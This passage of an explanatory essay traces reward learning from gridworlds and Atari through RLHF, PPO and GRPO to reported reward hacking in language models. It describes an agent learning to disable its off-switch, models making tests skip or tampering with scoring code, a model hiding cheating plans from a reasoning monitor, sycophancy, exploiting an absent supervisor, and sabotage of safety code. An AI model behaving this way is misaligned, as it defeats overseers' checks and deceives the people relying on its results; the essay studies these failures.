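The off-switch result follows from how the two algorithms learn. An interruption cell stops the agent half the time, and a button further away disables the cell. A2C learns from what happens under its own policy, including the interruptions, so pressing the button increases its expected reward. Rainbow learns off-policy, so interruptions do not lower its value estimates and it does not learn to avoid them.

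The same property hurt Rainbow in another grid, where a flask of whisky is worth 5 points but makes 90% of the agent's later moves random. Rainbow drank it because it estimated its future reward as if it would still walk straight to the goal afterwards. When DeepMind replaced the Q-learning update with Sarsa, which learns from the actions the agent actually takes, the agent walked around the flask.

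Judging an agent by a score it cannot see may seem unfair, since nothing tells it that the bucket is a trick rather than a legitimate way of watering. Leike and colleagues accept that neither algorithm had any means of solving these problems, so the failures were no surprise. They argue that the problems are still worth studying because an agent gains reward by becoming more robust, but never by correcting a faulty reward. Better agents may therefore solve the robustness problems on their own, but people have to supply the missing information about what they want. One way to supply it is to have the agent learn the reward from people.

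### Learning a reward from pairs of clips

OpenAI and DeepMind had published a method for doing this in June 2017. A person can't score every step of an agent that trains for weeks of simulated time, so Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained a network to predict the person's judgement:

1. The agent acts in the environment, and the program cuts short clips of one to two seconds from its behaviour.
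2. A person watches two clips and picks the one in which better things happen. The person can also call a tie or answer "can't tell", in which case the program discards the pair.
3. The program adjusts a reward network so that the preferred clip has the higher total predicted reward.
4. The agent trains by ordinary RL, with the network's predictions in place of the game score.
5. The program takes new clips from the improved agent, and the cycle continues.

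The reward network gives every step a number. If R(A) and R(B) are the totals for two clips, the predicted chance that the person prefers clip A is:

P(A preferred) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))]

If the totals are 2 for A and 1 for B, the predicted chance that the person picks A is exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1)) = 7.39 / 10.11, or 73%. Training minimises a loss equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the person's actual choice. The loss is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if they pick B, so a surprising choice changes the weights more. The prediction depends only on the difference between the totals, as with the ratings of two chess players.

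People sometimes click the wrong clip, so the program assumes that 10% of choices are random. This changes the 73% to 71% and keeps every prediction between 5% and 95%. Without this limit, one careless answer could have a very large effect on the weights.

Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare clips because people found it hard to score them consistently. To save effort, they also trained three reward networks and showed people the clips on which the networks' predictions differed most. In some tasks, this worked worse than choosing clips at random.

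### Robots, Atari games and a backflip

The first tests used eight simulated robot tasks in MuJoCo and the seven Atari games from DeepMind's 2013 paper. The researchers hid the true reward from the agent and blacked out the score on the Atari screens. Most of the feedback came from contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm and took three to five seconds per comparison.

With 700 human comparisons per task, the robots did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. In one task, a four-legged robot learned better from people than from simulated answers based on the true reward, apparently because people were instructed to prefer a robot that stood upright. With 1,400 simulated answers, the method did slightly better on average than training on the true reward, perhaps because the network also rewarded behaviour that usually leads to reward.

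Results on Atari were more mixed, with 5,500 human comparisons per game:

- In *Beam Rider* and *Pong*, 3,300 simulated answers were enough to match or come close to ordinary RL.
- In *Breakout*, the agents improved but reached scores of only about 20 to 50.
- In *Q\*bert*, the agent trained by people never cleared the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing.
- In *Enduro*, human feedback beat training on the score with A3C. An agent that steers at random rarely overtakes a car, but people rewarded it for getting closer.

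Each result with human feedback comes from a single run, so small differences from the other methods mean little.

The contractors spent between half an hour and five hours on a task. In Atari, 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips show 275,000 steps, about 0.6% of the 50 million that the agent took. In their NIPS conference abstract, Christiano and colleagues give about 0.1% for the method, which is lower than these Atari settings imply. Even five hours of labour would cost only about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for a day's computing.

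The method was intended for tasks that have no ready-made reward. The researchers used 900 comparisons to teach a one-legged robot to do repeated backflips, which took less than an hour of a person's time and about 70 hours of simulated experience. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) compares this with a reward formula that took two hours to write by hand. The formula multiplies the speed of backward rotation by a factor that grows with height and a few other quantities. It also produced a backflip, but OpenAI considered it much less elegant.

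People still had to specify what they wanted, but in written guidance instead of reward code. The contractors had to interpret a short guide to good and bad play in each game. In *Seaquest*, good play meant shooting fish, collecting divers and not running out of air. Human judges could also reward only what they could see in a video, so the researchers removed the penalty for large motor forces that robot rewards usually include.

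### Fooling the network and fooling the judge

In one experiment with *Pong*, the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, and the reward network learned only part of what mattered. Some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to endless rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves. The network had never received judgements on play like this. Collecting new comparisons throughout training fixed the problem, because people could then mark these rallies as poor play.

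OpenAI tried to train a simulated robot hand to grasp objects, using human approval of video clips as a proxy reward. The agent learned to earn approval without a grasp by moving the hand between the camera and the object, so that the hand only appeared to be holding it. New comparisons would not have helped, because people preferred those clips and the reward network had learned their preference correctly. OpenAI added thick white lines to the picture to help people judge depth.

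Another weakness was that people can't approve of good play the agent never shows them. A follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), addressed this by first training the agent on recordings of a person playing, then improving it with up to 6,800 human comparisons. The combination beat pure imitation in seven of nine games and outscored the human demonstrators in two. Comparisons alone led to no progress in *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*. In most games, demonstrations roughly halved the human time needed to reach a given score.

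Most of these runs used simulated answers calculated from the game score, so they test the learning method better than they test human judges. Atari games were also useful for safety research because each has a true score. The researchers could therefore check whether a high predicted reward meant good play, which would not be possible in a task without a known reward. They report cases of reward hacking, in which the predicted reward was high but the play was poor.

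### From joysticks to sentences

Amodei told The Register that the results were so far limited to very simple environments, and suggested that people might one day give richer feedback in words (*OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer*, 2017). The next large application of the method was to language models.

The algorithm for this also came from work on games and robots. John Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI published PPO, the algorithm behind OpenAI Five, in July 2017 and tested it on MuJoCo tasks and Atari games. In 2019, Daniel Ziegler and other OpenAI researchers used it to train language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. A language model produces text one short piece at a time, which fits the RL framework easily. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, an action is the next piece of text, and the episode ends when the answer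 is complete. A reward network rates the whole answer. It is trained with the same formula as before, using people's comparisons of answers.

An Atari agent starts from random play and has nothing to lose. A language model already writes fluently, and PPO can destroy that fluency if odd text happens to score well. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the original model:

reward = network's rating − β · log(new probability of the answer / original probability)

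If the trained model is 20 times as likely as the original to give an answer, the natural logarithm of this ratio is 3.0, and with β = 0.1 the answer loses 0.3 points. The penalty keeps the model's output close to the kind of text that the reward network was trained to score.

The method produced familiar failures. Ziegler's models learned to summarise articles largely by copying whole sentences, which may have appealed to people who were checking accuracy quickly. In another run, a programming error reversed the sign of the reward. The penalty still kept the text fluent, and the model learned to produce the sexually explicit text that people had rated worst. In 2022, Leo Gao, Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the general effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one large reward network in place of human judges and trained smaller ones to imitate it. As a language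 model trained on a small network's ratings, the large network's ratings of its output first rose and then fell.

Despite these problems, the method was a commercial success. In OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-weight model trained with PPO on human preferences to answers from the original 175-billion-weight GPT-3. OpenAI used a similar method to train ChatGPT later that year.

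### Rewards from automatic checks

Luo and colleagues describe a long shift in RL environments from hand-written rewards given at every step towards sparse rewards and human preferences. Since 2024, part of the field has gone back to hand-written rules. Models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason by working on problems that a program can mark, like mathematics questions with known answers or coding tasks with tests. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, said it avoided reward networks when training an early version of R1 because large-scale training could lead the model to hack them.

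DeepSeek's algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), is a relative of PPO without a critic. The model attempts the same problem several times, and the program compares each attempt with the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If one of four attempts passes and earns a reward of 1 while the others earn 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The successful attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. If all four earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

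A human judge may get tired or be swayed by confident prose, but a marking program won't. However, like the score in an Atari game, the program measures only what somebody wrote code to measure. It may use a set of tests to judge whether a model's code works, for example, and a model that can edit files may be able to change the tests.

### Reward hacking in 2025 and 2026

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), by Bowen Baker and colleagues, describes reward hacking in OpenAI's own training. A model learning to program by RL found that it could end the test program early in a way that counted as success, or cause the tests to be skipped. It came to use both tricks on many of its training tasks. Its written reasoning often stated the plan, so a second model that read the reasoning caught far more cheating than one that saw only the actions.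 When OpenAI penalised the model for writing such plans, it kept cheating but stopped mentioning it.

Rewards based on human approval also remained a problem. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model flattered its users and agreed with them too readily. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check.

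METR, a non-profit outside the companies that measures what AI models can do, reported similar behaviour in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). It found that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 39 of 128 attempts at one set of research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 attempts at another. The model could see the whole scoring program in the first set, which probably explains much of the difference. In one task, o3 had to write a faster version of a calculation. Its code instead found the correct answer the scoring program had already computed, returned it, and disabled a function the scorer needed for accurate timing.

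By 2026 such cheating could change a model's headline result. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's June 2026 post gives GPT-5.6 Sol a horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success, though METR considered neither figure robust. The estimate depends heavily on the few longest tasks, so it can change greatly depending on how cheating on those tasks is scored.

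### Language models in the boat race

Developers rarely let outsiders retrain their largest models, so it is hard to find out why the cheating starts. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, therefore adapted DeepMind's earlier grids into text. They gave four models a drawing of the grid and a list of moves without explaining the aim or the rewards, and limited each game to 50 steps.

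In the boat race, GPT-5-mini ended up stepping between two cells, even after writing in its reasoning that it was going back and forth. Qwen3-235B-Thinking drove around the track. But GPT-5-mini's behaviour is weak evidence of reward hacking, because looping and racing can each earn about 25 points in 50 steps, at half a point per step. GPT-5-mini also collected less of the visible reward, averaging 9.4 points while Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned 24.1.

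A good hidden score could be just as misleading. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored well in the off-switch grid because it misclassified the interruption cell as an object to collect. It moved straight into the cell and, after the shutdown, inferred that it had collected the object.

The training experiments are more convincing. Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller Qwen models with GRPO on the visible reward alone. Before training, the models scored badly on both the visible and hidden measures, with no comparable gap between the two. After training on the boat race, models with 7 and 14 billion weights had learned the loop, earning about 22 visible points while their hidden scores ended near zero.

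In the absent-supervisor grid, the 7-billion-parameter model's better runs reached about 25 visible and 10 hidden points, and the 14-billion-parameter model's about 40 and 25. Çağatan and Zhao say that the gap is narrower for the larger model, but by these rounded figures it is 15 for both. A 30-point penalty would produce that gap if the agent took the forbidden shortcut in every unsupervised game, since half the games are unsupervised. The larger model's extra 15 visible points are roughly what it would gain by avoiding the shortcut only when the supervisor is present. If that is how it gained them, it improved at the task by learning to tell when the penalty applied.

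Çağatan and Zhao call these failures of exploration, because the models settled on a rewarding routine before they had tried the safe one. Prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer memory of past moves and finer feedback on individual steps did not help. But this explanation fits the two grids poorly. In the boat race, looping earns the same reward as racing, and in the other grid, taking the shortcut unsupervised earns more than going the long way round, so even a model that had explored everything would have had no reason to choose what the designers wanted.

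Poor exploration is a better explanation for the failures in the island grid, where the visible reward matches the designers' aim. Most of the smaller models learned to walk into the water, which ended the game and stopped them from losing a point per step. One run of the 14-billion-parameter model found the real goal, but other runs did not.

### How far the lessons from games apply

Çağatan and Zhao argue that agents in the grids and commercial systems fail by the same mechanism, strong optimisation of an imperfect proxy. The coding cases support this. A model that makes its tests skip themselves is doing much the same thing as the *Q\*bert* agent that found the blinking platforms, and in both cases the remedy is to repair the environment. Amodei and colleagues had predicted in 2016 that reward hacking would become more common as agents and environments grew more complex. Leike and colleagues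 made the more modest claim that an algorithm that behaves unsafely in a simple grid is unlikely to be safe in a more complicated environment.

Leike and colleagues acknowledged that their grids leave out every problem caused by complexity, and that passing a test can't prove an agent safe. Çağatan and Zhao have yet to show that their results carry over to models that write code or use tools. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of the 2016 problems with real-world cases and looks for aspects of the harm that such technical categories miss.

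The largest difference is that people can tell a language model what they want. When Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct that its aim was to complete laps, its average hidden score in the boat race rose from −9 to 22. An Atari agent could not be given such an instruction and had only the reward as information about its designers' aims. The instruction did not solve the problem, since Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 48 without it, but the improvement shows that part of the original failure was due to uncertainty about the task.

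A model can know the aim without pursuing it. When METR asked o3 whether the kind of cheating it had used matched what the user wanted, o3 said no in all ten trials. The word "cheating" therefore fits o3 better than it fits the *CoastRunners* agent.

A language model that learns to cheat for reward may also start to misbehave in other ways. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding tasks where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to the reward. In one test, it tried to sabotage code for safety research 12% of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in the coding tasks reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, although the model still cheated. Researchers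 could not have predicted this from the Atari experiments, because an agent that knows only one game has no wider behaviour to change.
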